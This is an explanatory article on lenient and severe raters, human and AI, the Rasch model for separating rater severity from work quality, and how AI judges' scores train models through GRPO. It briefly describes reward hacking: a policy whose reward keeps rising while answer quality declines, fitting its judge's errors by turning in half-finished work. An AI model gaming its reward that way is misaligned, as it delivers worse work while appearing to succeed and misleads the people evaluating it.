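# Lenient and Severe AI Raters, and What Models Learn from Their Scores

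## Leniency, severity and the path from a score to a trained model

Severity is a rater's systematic tendency to give lower scores than a reference does for work of the same quality. Leniency is the tendency to give higher ones. Psychologists have studied both since the 1920s, mostly in staff appraisal and essay marking. Language models now do much of this rating. An AI judge is a language model that scores work by people or other models, or decides whether to accept it. It can be severe or lenient, as a human examiner can. Developers also use AI judges' scores to train other models.

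In the October 2001 sitting of TestDaF, a test of German as a foreign language, Rater 13 put one essay at level 3, while Rater 03, working under the same scoring guidelines, put it at level 4. The scale has only four steps (below level 3, then levels 3, 4 and 5). Thomas Eckes, who analyses the marks in the Council of Europe's *Reference Supplement to the Manual for Relating Language Examinations* (2009), shows that the difference extended beyond this essay. Of the 21 essays both raters marked, they gave five the same level, differed by one level on ten and by two levels on six, and Rater 03 never gave the lower mark. The gap averages just over one level. The two still broadly agreed on which essays were better, with their marks correlating at .66, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relation and 0 none.

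Eckes distinguishes consensus, which is how often raters give identical marks, from consistency, which is how far they put the work in the same order. Raters 13 and 03 have little consensus but a fair amount of consistency, and a correlation measures only consistency. Their correlation would still be .66 if every mark Rater 03 gave were a full grade lower. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, likewise notes that in machine marking, correlations and rank orders by construction do not measure severity, however large it is.

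The marks also do not show which rater was right. Rater 13 may be severe, Rater 03 may be lenient, or both. Closer agreement would not show this either. Rater 13 and Rater 16 gave the same level on 12 of 20 essays, as we would expect whether both were accurate or both were equally severe.

### Severity and its neighbours

Any claim about severity therefore needs a reference point, and researchers have not always chosen a good one. Kneeland seems to have introduced the word "lenient" for raters in 1929, and Ford added "severe" in 1931. In *Rating the Ratings*, Saal, Downey and Lahey (1980) reviewed more than twenty then-recent articles and found four competing definitions. Some researchers meant a rating higher or lower than the person's work deserves, which presupposes a true level that nobody can observe. Others meant a shift of the average rating away from the midpoint of the scale. Comparing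 the average with the midpoint was by far the most popular way to compute leniency, but it assumes that average work belongs at the midpoint, and employers select and train staff to perform above it. Likewise, an average of 8 out of 10 from an AI judge does not prove leniency, because the answers may have been good.

A plain average can also mislead when raters score different sets of answers. *Agents-as-Peers* (2026) has twelve AI agents mark one another's answers and defines "judge generosity", the inverse of severity, as the mean score an agent gives to the others. Agents whose own answers earned higher marks tended to give lower ones (a correlation of −.69). These agents may have stricter standards, but some of the correlation may come from how the average is calculated. It leaves out an agent's own answers, so the best agent is the only judge that doesn't score the best answers. It is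 safer to compare a rater's scores with trusted scores, or other raters' scores, for the same work.

Compression is the use of too narrow a part of the scale, so that good and bad work receive similar scores. When scores bunch in the middle, the pattern is called central tendency. Jin and Eckes (2022), in *Detecting Rater Centrality Effects in Performance Assessments*, explain that severity lowers the average score, while central tendency reduces the spread, in each case by more than the performances themselves would explain. Saal and colleagues distinguish central tendency from compression in general, because a rater can also crowd scores near the top or the bottom. Rater 01 in the German data did this, giving level 4 or 5 to all 20 essays, eleven of which a colleague put at level 3. Among AI judges, researchers have mostly reported central tendency. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026)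 cites several studies in which scores cluster towards the middle, with few at the extremes.

Halo occurs when a rater's overall impression of a piece of work, or one striking feature of it, influences all the marks the rater gives it, say for content, structure and vocabulary. The marks are then more alike than the work warrants. The psychologist Edward Thorndike described the effect in 1920.

Differential severity is severity that varies with the kind or quality of the work. For example, a rater might score every essay strictly except the long ones. Myford and Wolfe (2003), in *Detecting and measuring rater effects using many-facet Rasch measurement*, treat it as one of five rater effects, alongside severity, central tendency, halo and randomness. In AI judges, the familiar cases are giving higher scores to longer answers regardless of quality and to the judge's own output.

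### A score in four parts

Most of these effects fit into one equation:

score = offset + slope × quality + a term for the kind of work + noise

Quality here means what a trusted reference would find, measured relative to average work, which has a quality of 0. The equation loosely resembles the many-facet Rasch model, which examiners use to estimate severity separately from quality. *Detecting Rater Effects with a Multi-Faceted Rating Scale Model* (1997) arranges the common rater effects along three scales, from harsh to lenient, from central to extreme, and from accurate to random, which correspond roughly to the equation's offset, slope and noise.

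Suppose several judges mark the same three essays out of 10. Essay A is weak (quality −2), B is average (0) and C is strong (+2). B is also much the longest. Leaving noise aside, the scores might look like this:

| Judge | Offset | Slope | Essay A | Essay B | Essay C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 6 | 1 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| Severe | 4 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Compressed | 6 | 0.2 | 5.6 | 6 | 6.4 |
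| Adds 3 points for great length | 6 | 1 | 4 | 9 | 8 |
| Very lenient | 10 | 1 | 8 | 10 | 10 |

The severe judge takes two points off every essay. This offset changes only the mean, so the spread and the ranking stay the same.

The slope determines how widely the scores are spread. A judge with a slope of 0.2 has the right mean and, before any noise or rounding, the right ranking, but only 0.4 of a point separates each essay from the next. A little noise can reverse that order, and if the judge must give whole numbers, all three essays get a 6. The same row shows why compression and severity are hard to separate in practice. This judge is 1.6 points lenient to the weak essay and 1.6 points severe to the strong one, so compression is the same thing as differential severity by quality, and adding a constant to the scores cannot correct it. Sunkavalli found this pattern among AI judges on two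 of four sets of English essays, no sign of it on a third, and the reverse on the fourth.

The term for the kind of work is the one that ranks worse work above better. All long essays gain the same three points, so their order relative to each other stays the same, but rankings between kinds do change, as when B overtakes C. The mean score shifts by the term's average value. The spread of scores usually grows, though it can shrink if the favoured kind happens to be weak.

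Noise averages out of the mean over many pieces of work, but it widens the spread of scores and randomly changes the ranking. Averaging several scores from the same AI judge reduces noise, but the other three parts are the same every time, so, as Sunkavalli observes, the result is steadier but no more accurate.

The very lenient judge in the last row would have given essay C a 12, but the scale stops at 10. This is called saturation, when many different answers receive the same top or bottom score. An offset leaves the ranking intact only if the scale has room for it and one rater marks every answer. When several raters share the work, a candidate's rank depends on which rater they happen to get, and differences in compression matter too. Jin and Eckes report an earlier analysis in which correcting for raters' central tendency as well as their severity, rather than for severity alone, moved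 examinees by about five ranks on average in writing and three in speaking.

Seeing halo requires a separate equation for each criterion, because halo shows up as leftover errors that rise and fall together across criteria.

### Scores, verdicts and comparisons

How much this matters depends on the task the rater is given. An absolute score, such as 7 out of 10, includes all four parts of the equation.

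A pass/fail verdict compares a score, whether or not the rater states it, with a cut, the threshold for acceptance. A rater's severity can therefore change the verdict on work close to the cut, but not on work far from it. If a university had admitted writers at level 4 or above, Rater 13 would have let in 6 of the 21 and Rater 03 would have let in 17. A wrong verdict is either a false accept, which passes work that a trusted reference would fail, or a false reject, which fails work that the reference would pass. A severe offset and a high cut have the same effect on verdicts, so nobody can tell them apart from the verdicts alone.

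A pairwise comparison records only which of two pieces is better, not whether either is good. The rater's offset applies to both pieces, so it cancels, but the term for the kind of work remains when the two pieces differ in kind. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reprints a judge prompt from MT-Bench, a benchmark for chat models. The prompt presents a question and two answers and asks for a verdict of A, B or a tie. Much of it warns against this kind of distortion, instructing the judge not to be influenced by the order of the answers, their length or the names of the assistants. Compression also makes comparisons less reliable, because noise determines the winner more often when a judge barely separates good from bad.

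### From a judge's score to a trained model

A policy is the model being trained, treated as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible answer to a prompt. A reward is the number that training tries to raise. Lambert's example is a thermostat that earns one point whenever the room is within two degrees of the target. At first it switches the heater on and off at random. Over many trials it learns to switch the heater on when the room is cold, because that earns more points. For a language model, the prompt corresponds to the room temperature and the whole answer to the switching, but no instrument measures the quality of an answer as a thermometer measures temperature. In the older method, the reward comes from a reward model trained on people's choices between pairs of answers. An AI judge can also provide the reward.

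A program sends the judge the prompt, the answer and often a rubric, which is a written list of criteria, sometimes with weights. The judge writes an assessment that ends in a number or a verdict. The program extracts the number, which it may rescale to lie between 0 and 1, or converts the verdict to 1 or 0. It passes only the resulting number to the training algorithm. If the judge compares answers instead, its choices can be used to train a reward model.

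The most important algorithm here is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek's DeepSeekMath paper introduced. The policy writes several answers to one prompt, and the judge scores each of them. To calculate an answer's advantage, GRPO subtracts the group's average score from the answer's score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation, a measure of spread. If the scores are 4, 6, 6 and 8, the average is 6. The answer that scored 8 has a positive advantage, so the update makes it more probable. The answer that scored 4 has a negative advantage and becomes less probable, while the two that scored 6 have zero advantage, so their scores don't push the update either way. Every token (a word or piece of a word) in an answer shares that answer's advantage, and a penalty usually keeps the policy from drifting far from the model it started as. This process repeats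 with new prompts, often for thousands of rounds.

*OR Else* (2026) notes that how much the policy can learn from a group depends on the group's size and how much its rewards vary. If a group has four identical scores, the policy learns nothing from it. Because only differences within a group count, some distortions in a judge's scores cancel out, while others affect the policy.

Two questions follow. The first is whether telling a judge to "be a harsh grader" only lowers its offset or raises its cut, as the prompt's writer presumably wants. The instruction might instead flatten the slope, push all the weak answers down to the same bottom score, or lower the scores of one kind of answer more than another. In a table of average scores, each of these would look like a stricter judge.

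The other question is whether a policy trained on harsh or generous scores acquires a distorted standard. Training raises the reward, whatever the reward measures. Lambert describes runs in which the reward keeps climbing while the real quality of the answers peaks and then declines. A distorted standard could mean two things, and a model might show either without the other. Its answers could fit the judge's errors, for example by being half-finished because the judge used to pass half-finished work. It could also mark the work of others as its judge did.

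## Why human raters are lenient or severe, and what it does to the people rated

Both questions also arise with human raters. Since the 1940s, trainers have told managers to stop rating so generously, and a few researchers have checked whether this made the ratings better or only lower. Pupils and employees spend years under strict or easy graders, and some adjust how hard they work. Much of raters' leniency has little to do with how well they can tell good work from bad.

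### What the rating is for

In 1951 Taylor and Wherry proposed that supervisors would rate more generously when a rating decided someone's pay or promotion than when only researchers would see it. Over the next four decades, roughly half the studies of this idea supported it. *Where all the Children are Above Average* (Jawahar and Williams, 1998) pooled 22 experiments (total sample 57,775) in which researchers had varied the purpose of the rating. Ratings for administrative purposes were about a third of a standard deviation higher (.32) than ratings for research or staff development. If scores follow a bell curve, the average administrative rating would be higher than about 63% of the ratings given for research or staff development.

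Because the experimenters changed the purpose and left the performance alone, this gap is evidence of leniency that doesn't require anyone to know what the employees deserved. Its exact size is less secure. Three studies supplied 92% of the sample, so Jawahar and Williams gave every study equal weight. That produced a raw difference of .25, which they raised to .32 to allow for the unreliability of ratings. The effect also varied a great deal between studies, and in some settings it may run the other way. It was largest where the rating had consequences:

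| Larger effect | Size | Smaller effect | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real workplaces | .41 | Laboratories | .09 |
| Managers as raters | .50 | Students as raters | .22 |
| Bosses rating subordinates | .40 | Subordinates rating bosses | .09 |
| Raters who watched people live | .41 | Raters who watched videotapes | −.04 |

Some of these figures rest on very few studies (six for laboratories, two for videotapes), but they are consistent with each other. Taylor and Wherry called the ratings that managers inflate "for keeps". Jawahar and Williams also cite earlier researchers who argued that managers recognise poor performance well enough, but that it is difficult to get them to write it down.

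If this kind of inflation raised every rating by the same amount, administrative ratings would be too high but just as informative as research ratings. Jawahar and Williams describe two earlier meta-analyses that disagree on this. In one, job interview scores correlated .47 with the interviewees' later research ratings and .36 with administrative ratings, which suggests that inflation also blurs real differences. In the other, scores on two intelligence tests correlated more strongly with administrative ratings (.83) than with research ratings (.57). The .83 comes from only ten studies with 581 people, and its authors attributed the result to sampling error. The interview result is probably the better guide, although neither meta-analysis compared the two kinds of rating for the same employees.

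For *Behind the Mask* (1987), Longenecker, Sims and Gioia interviewed 60 executives about how they appraised their staff. The executives described raising ratings to win a subordinate a pay rise, avoid a confrontation or keep a period of poor performance off the written record. They also described lowering ratings for reasons such as pushing someone to work harder or punishing a rebellious subordinate who otherwise performed well. The interviews can't establish how common this is, but they show that the same manager may deliberately be lenient to one person and severe to another, which is differential severity rather than an offset. A research summary by the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST, 2010) describes a similar pattern in work by Wang, Wong and Kwong, in which raters inflated the marks of people at one level of performance and deflated those of people at another,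 depending on the raters' goals.

Managers can inflate ratings even when they want to be accurate. A manager who thinks it is worse to underrate a colleague than to overrate one will round up whenever they are unsure, so they will be more lenient the less they know about the colleague's work.

### Temperament and habit

Purpose and politics explain why ratings rise in some situations, but not why two managers in the same situation rate differently. J. P. Guilford suggested in 1954 that leniency is a lasting tendency of the rater, and *Stability of Rater Leniency* (Kane, Bernardin and colleagues, 1995) found it relatively stable in three real appraisal settings. *Rater leniency and performance appraisal discomfort* found a similar result among 178 business students who rated the other members of their groups on three projects. Students whose answers to a 20-item questionnaire showed more discomfort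 with appraising people were predictably more lenient.

In real workplaces, a manager may look consistently lenient because they have a strong team that earns high ratings year after year. *Leniency of Raters across Time-Points* summarises a case in which five managers assessed 238 workers on four occasions, and Hung and Wang (2012) modelled how each manager's severity changed. The managers followed no predictable pattern over time, except that Rater 2 was always the most severe. This put Rater 2's workers at a disadvantage if their department was as good as the others, but the ratings may have been accurate if it was weaker.

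Personality may partly explain why some raters are consistently lenient or severe. Bernardin, Cooke and Villanova (2000), in *Conscientiousness and agreeableness as predictors of rating leniency*, gave personality tests to 111 students who also rated their peers. They expected agreeable students to give higher ratings and conscientious students to give lower ones. Agreeable raters were more lenient, perhaps because they value harmony and dislike giving bad news. In a later study, Bernardin, Tyler and Villanova (2009) found that agreeable raters were especially generous to the least effective performers. This raises low ratings more than high ones, so it flattens the slope as well as adding a positive offset. Average performers lose most, because their ratings no longer set them apart from poor performers.

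A temporary goal can raise ratings just as a lenient temperament can. Wong and Kwong (2007) primed students to maintain harmony in their group, and those students then rated their peers more highly.

### Is leniency an error?

Murphy and Cleveland, in *Understanding Performance Appraisal* (1995), object to calling these effects errors. In their view, a rating is a message that a manager sends for a reason, and it may differ greatly from the manager's private judgement. For example, a manager who gives a mediocre employee a good rating to motivate them hasn't misjudged the employee. On this account, teaching managers to judge better wouldn't fix inflated ratings, but changing what they gain or lose by rating honestly would.

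High ratings may also be accurate rather than lenient, since poor workers tend to leave or lose their jobs. People who are good at one part of a job are often good at others, so similar marks across criteria needn't be a halo effect. Some disagreement between raters may be useful, if two supervisors see different sides of an employee's work. *Uncertainty about Rater Variance and Small Dimension Effects Impact Reliability* finds that counting even a moderate share of the differences between raters as information rather than error brings the estimated reliability of supervisors' ratings much closer to the usual standards.

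Researchers have also measured leniency in ways that give contradictory results. Saal and colleagues describe their own comparison, in which police sergeants rated their subordinates on two kinds of form, an ordinary graphic scale and a "mixed standard" scale. The mixed standard form produced less leniency as measured by the average rating, but the graphic form produced less as measured by skewness, or how lopsidedly the ratings piled up at the favourable end. The researchers could have recommended either form, depending on which statistic they chose.

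These objections are strong against claims that treat a high average as proof of leniency. They are weaker against the experiments on rating purpose, where the same kind of performance earned different ratings. They are weaker still when several people mark the same essay, because the markers have all read the same words, while two supervisors may have seen different behaviour.

### Trained essay markers still differ

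Essay marking is also mostly free of office politics, because a marker in a large examination doesn't know the candidate and will never have to face them. If managers were lenient only because of pay, friendship and wanting to avoid awkward conversations, trained markers should all be about equally severe.

*Examining Rater Errors in the Assessment of Written Composition* (Engelhard, 1994) analysed 264 compositions from a 1990 writing test for eighth-graders in the US state of Georgia. Fifteen raters had marked the compositions, and so had a committee whose marks served as a check. The raters differed significantly in severity, even after a statistical model had allowed for the compositions' quality. About 80% of all the ratings fell in the two middle categories of the scale, and two raters showed signs of a halo effect.

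The two TestDaF markers who disagreed by a whole level were not unusual either. In *Examining Rater Effects in TestDaF Writing and Speaking Performance Assessments* (2005), Eckes found that raters differed strongly in severity in both parts of the German examination. Each rater was fairly consistent across candidates but much less so across the marking criteria, so a rater who was strict overall could be relatively mild on one criterion. Adjusting each rater's scores by a single amount would therefore leave some of the distortion.

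So raters are lenient or severe for at least two kinds of reasons. Some know what the work is worth but give it a different score, while others disagree about what it is worth. Telling raters to stop being lenient addresses the first kind more directly than the second.

### Telling raters not to be lenient

For decades, the standard remedy for leniency and halo was "rater error training", in which a trainer defines these errors, shows examples and tells trainees to avoid them. Bittner described a version in 1948. The training worked by its own measures, since average ratings fell afterward and marks on different criteria became less alike. Latham, Wexley and Pursell reported in 1975 that the benefit of one three-day workshop with practice and feedback lasted six months.

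Researchers assumed that ratings with fewer such "errors" were more accurate. Stamoulis (1990), in *The Effects of Frame-of-Reference and Rater Error Training*, counts only three published studies before 1981 that measured accuracy after error training, and none of them found an improvement.

Bernardin and Pence (1980) found that error training made ratings less accurate. They suspected that such training mainly teaches people what a respectable set of ratings looks like, with a low average and varied marks for each person. They gave one group of undergraduates error training. A second group spent 45 minutes discussing what the job involved, why fair ratings matter, and what high, medium and low performance would look like on each part of the job. A third group had no training. All of them then rated performances for which separate raters had supplied target scores, and Bernardin and Pence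 measured the average distance between each student's ratings and the targets. Stamoulis reports that the error-trained students gave lower and more varied ratings than the untrained ones, as instructed, but their ratings were further from the targets. Bernardin and Pence concluded that the students had acquired a new "response set", a habit of using the scale in a certain way whatever the performance.

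The result is the closest human parallel to telling an AI judge to be strict. To see how it can happen, suppose the target scores for three employees are 6, 5 and 3 out of 7, and an untrained rater gives those scores. After a warning about leniency, the rater takes a point off each and gives 5, 4 and 2. The new ratings look more rigorous, but the average error has risen from 0 to 1. If the rater had started one point too high, the same change would have corrected the scores exactly. The warning leads both raters to score lower without showing either one how accurate their original scores were.

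In this example the order of the three employees stays the same. Bernardin and Pence's measure can't show whether their students' ratings also preserved the order, because it counts any distance from the target as error, whether the rater has shifted every score or jumbled them. Hedge and Kavanagh (1988) trained university supervisors and measured accuracy by correlation, which doesn't change when every score shifts by the same amount. According to Stamoulis, accuracy fell among the supervisors given error training, so their ratings had become worse at separating good performance from bad, not just lower.

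The warnings about halo may have caused more of this than the warnings about leniency. A rater who has heard that similar marks are suspicious may invent differences between the strengths of an employee who is good at everything. Raters in the existing studies usually received both warnings, so the effects of the two are hard to separate.

In other experiments, training did no harm but did not improve accuracy either. Borman's *Format and Training Effects on Rating Accuracy and Rater Errors* (1979) adapted a workshop that had previously reduced rating errors. College students rated short videotapes of actors performing two jobs from scripts written to show set levels of effectiveness. The scripts gave Borman a good idea of what each rating should be, and the training did not bring the students' ratings closer to it.

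Pulakos (1983), in *A Comparison of Two Rater Training Programs*, randomly assigned 108 raters to error training, accuracy training, both or neither. Accuracy training familiarised raters with the rating scale and the behaviour it referred to. Error training reduced halo but had no effect on leniency or accuracy. Accuracy training made ratings more accurate and less lenient, although the trainers had not set out to teach raters about leniency. Raters given both kinds of training were less accurate than those given accuracy training alone.

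Stamoulis tested an explanation for these mixed results. If error training imposes a new habit, it should reduce accuracy most for raters whose standards were already sound, and little for those whose standards were odd. This prediction follows the same logic as the subtraction example, but Stamoulis did not find that pattern. It remains unclear why error training reduces accuracy in some experiments but not in others. On balance, telling people to avoid leniency can change the distribution of their scores without making the scores more accurate, and sometimes makes them less accurate.

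### Teaching a shared standard

In 1981, Bernardin and Buckley proposed an alternative called frame-of-reference training. It assumes that raters differ because they have different ideas of good work. Trainees read a job description and discuss what the job requires. They then rate three employees from written descriptions and explain their ratings. Experienced staff have already judged the three employees' work to be outstanding, average and unsatisfactory. The trainer gives the correct ratings and the reasons for them, and the group discusses any ratings that were far off. While error training tells raters which way to move, this method also shows them how far they are from the standard and on which kinds of work.

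*Rater training for performance appraisal* (Woehr and Huffcutt, 1994) reviewed four kinds of rater training and found that frame-of-reference training increased accuracy the most. *Rater training revisited* (Roch, Woehr and colleagues, 2012) repeated the analysis with more than four times as many studies and again found that this training improves accuracy, though more on some measures than on others.

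The choice of accuracy measure matters a good deal if the aim is to remove severity. In 1955 the psychologist Lee Cronbach split accuracy into four parts. One, called elevation, depends on whether a rater's overall average is right, so it corresponds to the offset. The other three concern differences between the people rated, between the criteria, and between each person's particular strengths and weaknesses. In the Stamoulis experiment, frame-of-reference training improved these three parts but not elevation. Roch and colleagues found the largest gains in the accuracy of observing behaviour and on Borman's measure, which ignores the offset because it is a correlation.

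The claim that a shared standard helps raters tell performances apart is better supported than the claim that it makes them equally severe, though there is some evidence for the second. Pulakos's accuracy training, a close relative of the method, reduced leniency. McIntyre, Smith and Hassett (1984) found the clearest gain on distance from the target scores, a measure that includes the offset.

Frame-of-reference training does not always work. Maniar, in *The effect of rater training on the reliability and validity*, randomly assigned 47 surgeons to receive the training or none, then had them assess trainees who were stitching and tying knots. The training had no significant effect on the assessments. Surgeons may already share a standard for stitching, which would have left little to teach. Bernardin and Pence's early version of the training, which had no practice ratings or feedback, did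 better than error training but not better than no training at all. Without feedback, raters cannot find out that their standards differ from everyone else's.

### What grading standards do to the people graded

If raters can't easily be brought to one standard, it matters how their different standards affect the people they rate. A strict teacher might motivate pupils or discourage them, while a lenient one might give them confidence or a reason to stop working.

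Figlio and Lucas (2004), in *Do High Grading Standards Affect Student Performance?*, studied every pupil in the third, fourth and fifth grades of a large school district over four years. They measured each teacher's strictness by comparing the grades the teacher gave with the pupils' results on tests the teacher did not mark. A teacher who gave a B where others gave an A for similar test results counted as strict. Because most children have several teachers over the years, Figlio and Lucas could compare the same child's progress under strict and easy graders. Children gained more on the tests in years when they had strict graders. How much a pupil benefited depended on how their attainment compared with that of the class.

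University students seem to respond similarly. In *Real Costs of Nominal Grade Inflation?* (2010), Babcock compared different offerings of the same course by the same instructor, using twelve terms of course evaluations from the University of California, San Diego, in which students reported their study hours and expected grades. Students studied about half as much when the average expected grade was an A as when it was a C. The material may have differed somewhat between terms, and study time isn't the same as learning. But the estimated effect is large for a change that seems only to relabel the grading scale.

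Evidence from the workplace suggests the opposite. *The Determinants and Performance Effects of Managers' Performance Evaluation Biases* (Bol, 2011) examined ratings at a financial-services firm and separated leniency from compression. Managers did more of both when information about an employee was hard to gather and when they had a close relationship with the employee. Employees improved less after compressed ratings, but those with lenient managers went on to perform better. Bol argues that people who feel fairly treated are more motivated, which is close to what the executives in *Behind the Mask* believed they were achieving. The data can't rule out that some lenient managers were also better at managing.

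The conflict may be smaller than it looks. When the average grade in a course is an A, there is little room left at the top of the scale. Babcock's students may have worked less because extra effort could no longer earn a visibly better grade, which is closer to the compression that did harm in Bol's firm than to pure leniency. The settings also differ, since a generous rating at work can bring money and goodwill from someone the employee sees every day, while a generous grade from a teacher mostly removes the need to do more. Settling the matter would take a study that assigns strict and lenient graders at random and varies compression separately, which none of these studies did.

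In each case people were responding to what they believed about the grading standard. Babcock's students reported the grades they expected, and they had decided how much to study before they received their final grades. Students hear which instructors are easy, and employees at a firm where nearly everyone receives four out of five learn that a four is ordinary. They can then do less, aim for the few marks that still distinguish them, or discount the praise and keep their own standards. A grader's reputation alone can therefore influence people's work before the grader gives any marks.

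## How severity is separated from quality

A grader's reputation for strictness or leniency can be wrong, because it rests on marks that also depend on the quality of the work. In an analysis of German essay markers for the Council of Europe, Eckes estimates that Rater 14 was stricter than Rater 10, although their average marks were nearly the same, at 3.45 and 3.48 (counting "below level 3" as a 2). The essays Rater 10 marked were weaker than most, while Rater 14's were stronger. On essays of average quality, Rater 10 would have averaged an estimated 3.94 and Rater 14 only 3.15.

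These estimates come from the many-facet Rasch model, which John Linacre published in 1989. It extends a model that Georg Rasch published in 1960 to describe how people answer test questions. Rasch's model has two facets, the person and the question. Linacre added others, most importantly the rater.

### The many-facet Rasch model

The model predicts how likely a rater is to give a particular mark rather than the one just below it:

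ln(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = quality − difficulty − severity − thresholdₖ

Pₖ is the probability that the rater gives category k, for example level 4, and Pₖ₋₁ is the probability of the next category down. Dividing one by the other gives the odds of the higher mark, and ln is the natural logarithm. The terms on the right are:

- Quality: how good the work is or, in an exam, how proficient the candidate is.
- Difficulty: how hard it is to earn high marks on this task or criterion.
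- Severity: how reluctant this rater is to give high marks.
- Threshold: how hard it is to get category k rather than k−1. In the German data the thresholds for levels 3, 4 and 5 were −3.60, −0.10 and 3.70.

All four terms are in logits, the unit of log-odds. Zero logits means even odds, and each additional logit multiplies the odds by about 2.72. Because the terms share a scale, we can compare them directly. For example, the German raters' severities spanned 4.64 logits, almost a third of the range between the weakest and strongest candidates.

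A pass/fail task has only one threshold. If a piece of work has a quality of 1.0, and the difficulty and threshold are both 0, the log-odds of a pass from a lenient rater with a severity of −0.5 are 1.0 − (−0.5) = 1.5. The odds are e^1.5, or about 4.48 to 1, so the probability of a pass is 4.48 / 5.48 = 0.82. For a severe rater with a severity of +1.5, the log-odds are 1.0 − 1.5 = −0.5, the odds are about 0.61 to 1, and the probability is 0.38.

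The same two raters would hardly differ over excellent work. If the quality were 5.0, they would pass it with probabilities of 0.996 and 0.97. A constant difference in logits therefore affects marks most for borderline work and least towards either end of the scale, where a rater has little room to go higher or lower.

With more categories, the model gives a probability for each mark. Rater 13 has a severity of 2.09 and Rater 03 has one of −2.01. On a criterion of average difficulty, an essay of quality 2 has a 49% chance of getting level 3 from Rater 13 and the same chance of getting level 4. Rater 03 would most likely give it level 5, with a probability of 57%.

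### Recovering a fair score

We remove the rater's influence by running the calculation backwards. Suppose the two pass/fail raters each judge a large pile of work, all of the same unknown quality, and the lenient one passes 82% and the severe one 38%. As log-odds, these rates are 1.5 and −0.5. Adding back each rater's severity gives 1.5 − 0.5 = 1.0 for the lenient rater and −0.5 + 1.5 = 1.0 for the severe one, so the work has a quality of 1.0. The fair score is the result we would expect from a rater of average severity, which is 0 here. Such a rater would pass 73% of this work.

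In practice each piece of work gets only a few marks, and nobody knows the raters' severities beforehand, so software has to estimate them together with the candidates' abilities and the tasks' difficulties. It looks for values at which the model's predicted total marks for each candidate, task and rater equal the actual totals, as Winsteps' *Brief Explanation of the theory behind Many-Facets Rasch Measurement* describes.

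Raters 13 and 16, the two most severe in the German exam, scored Examinee 111. Their marks averaged 4.33, which rounds to level 4, but the fair average, adjusted for rater severity, was 4.84, which rounds to level 5. Across all 307 candidates, the adjustment would have changed 53 final levels (17.3%), lowering 41 and raising 12. The original and fair averages still correlated at .96.

Adjusted scores are imprecise because each is usually based on six marks. Examinee 111's estimated proficiency was two standard errors above the line for level 5, so the higher level is fairly secure. The adjustment also moved Examinee 091 up to level 5, but that estimate was less than half a standard error above the line, so the change could easily be wrong.

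### What the estimates depend on

If two raters mark entirely different essays, no calculation can tell a severe rater from one who was given weak essays. Their work has to overlap, though the link can be indirect, through a third rater who shares essays with both. In the German exam, two raters marked each essay, but this alone would have left the panel in three groups with no essays in common. Rater 06 connected the groups by marking two essays from each of the other 17 raters' piles. Overlap is easier to arrange with AI judges because they can all mark everything. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) had 17 language models rate the same 1,600 news summaries that human annotators had already rated.

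The scale also needs a zero point, because adding one logit to every essay's quality and every rater's severity leaves the predicted marks unchanged. Analysts often set the panel's average severity to zero, but this only measures raters relative to each other, so a panel in which everyone is lenient looks normal. A trusted reference solves this problem. *Rater-Mediated Listening Assessment* (Eckes, 2020) set an expert's severity to zero and measured nine other raters relative to the expert. An anchor set, a fixed set of work with trusted scores, also provides such a reference.

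In *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026), nine AI models answered ten questions about each of several thousand social media comments. The questions ranged from whether the comment was disrespectful to whether it called for genocide. A scale built from the models' answers alone, with no human reference, put the comments in nearly the same order as a scale built from human answers (a rank correlation of .916). But the models set a much higher bar than humans did for the extreme questions, such as those about violence and genocide, so equal scores on the two scales would not mean the same thing.

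Finally, the raters have to behave roughly as the model predicts. To check this, analysts compare each mark with its predicted value and average the squared differences for each rater, scaled so that 1 is the expected amount of variation. A common rule accepts values from 0.5 to 1.5. A value well above 1 means the rater is erratic, while a value well below 1 means the marks are too uniform, perhaps because of central tendency, halo or conferring with a colleague.

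A very severe rater can easily pass this check. *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* (2020) points out that raters with very different severities should give different answers, and that what matters is each rater's consistency. The check can also miss a shared bias. If every rater on a panel favours long essays, the model will count length as quality, and the fit may look excellent.

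### Severity that depends on the category

So far the thresholds have been the same for every rater. But one rater may treat levels 3 and 4 as close together, while another treats them as far apart. The two could be equally severe on average and still disagree about who passes.

Two hypothetical raters, P and Q, both have an overall severity of 0. Rater P's thresholds for levels 3, 4 and 5 are −3, 0 and 3, while Rater Q's are −4, 1 and 3. Rater Q is more generous at level 3, giving a weak essay (quality −3.5) at least that level with a probability of 63%, against 38% for Rater P. Rater Q is stricter at level 4, giving an essay of quality 0 that level or above 27% of the time, against 50% for Rater P. If a university required level 4 for admission, borderline applicants would be much more likely to be admitted with Rater P, and the raters' overall severities would not show this difference.

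Of nine essays that Rater 13 put at level 4, Rater 16 put four at level 3 and three at level 5. Rater 16 therefore looks harsher than Rater 13 at the boundary between levels 3 and 4 and more generous at the boundary between levels 4 and 5, but nine essays are too few to be sure.

The remedy is to estimate a separate set of thresholds for each rater. *When Cut Scores Impact Human Ratings* tests a model of this kind on simulated data and real essay marks. Category-dependent severity changed pass/fail decisions, and the standard model, which does not account for it, also gave biased estimates of raters' overall severity. However, separate thresholds require more data. One rule of thumb is to have at least ten marks in every category, which is hard to reach for each rater when some categories are rare.

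### Why agreement statistics miss severity

People who evaluate AI judges more often report a single agreement statistic, usually a correlation or a weighted kappa. Weighted kappa compares the disagreement between two raters with the disagreement we would expect by chance, and large gaps count for more than small ones. In the common "quadratic" version, a gap of two points counts four times as much as a gap of one. Here three judges mark five essays out of 10:

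| | Reference | Severe judge | Lenient judge | Muddled judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay A | 3 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Essay B | 4 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Essay C | 5 | 3 | 7 | 3 |
| Essay D | 6 | 4 | 8 | 7 |
| Essay E | 7 | 5 | 9 | 6 |
| Average difference from reference | – | −2 | +2 | 0 |
| Correlation with reference | – | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Quadratic weighted kappa | – | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The severe and lenient judges have perfect correlations, because the calculation subtracts each judge's own average before comparing anything.

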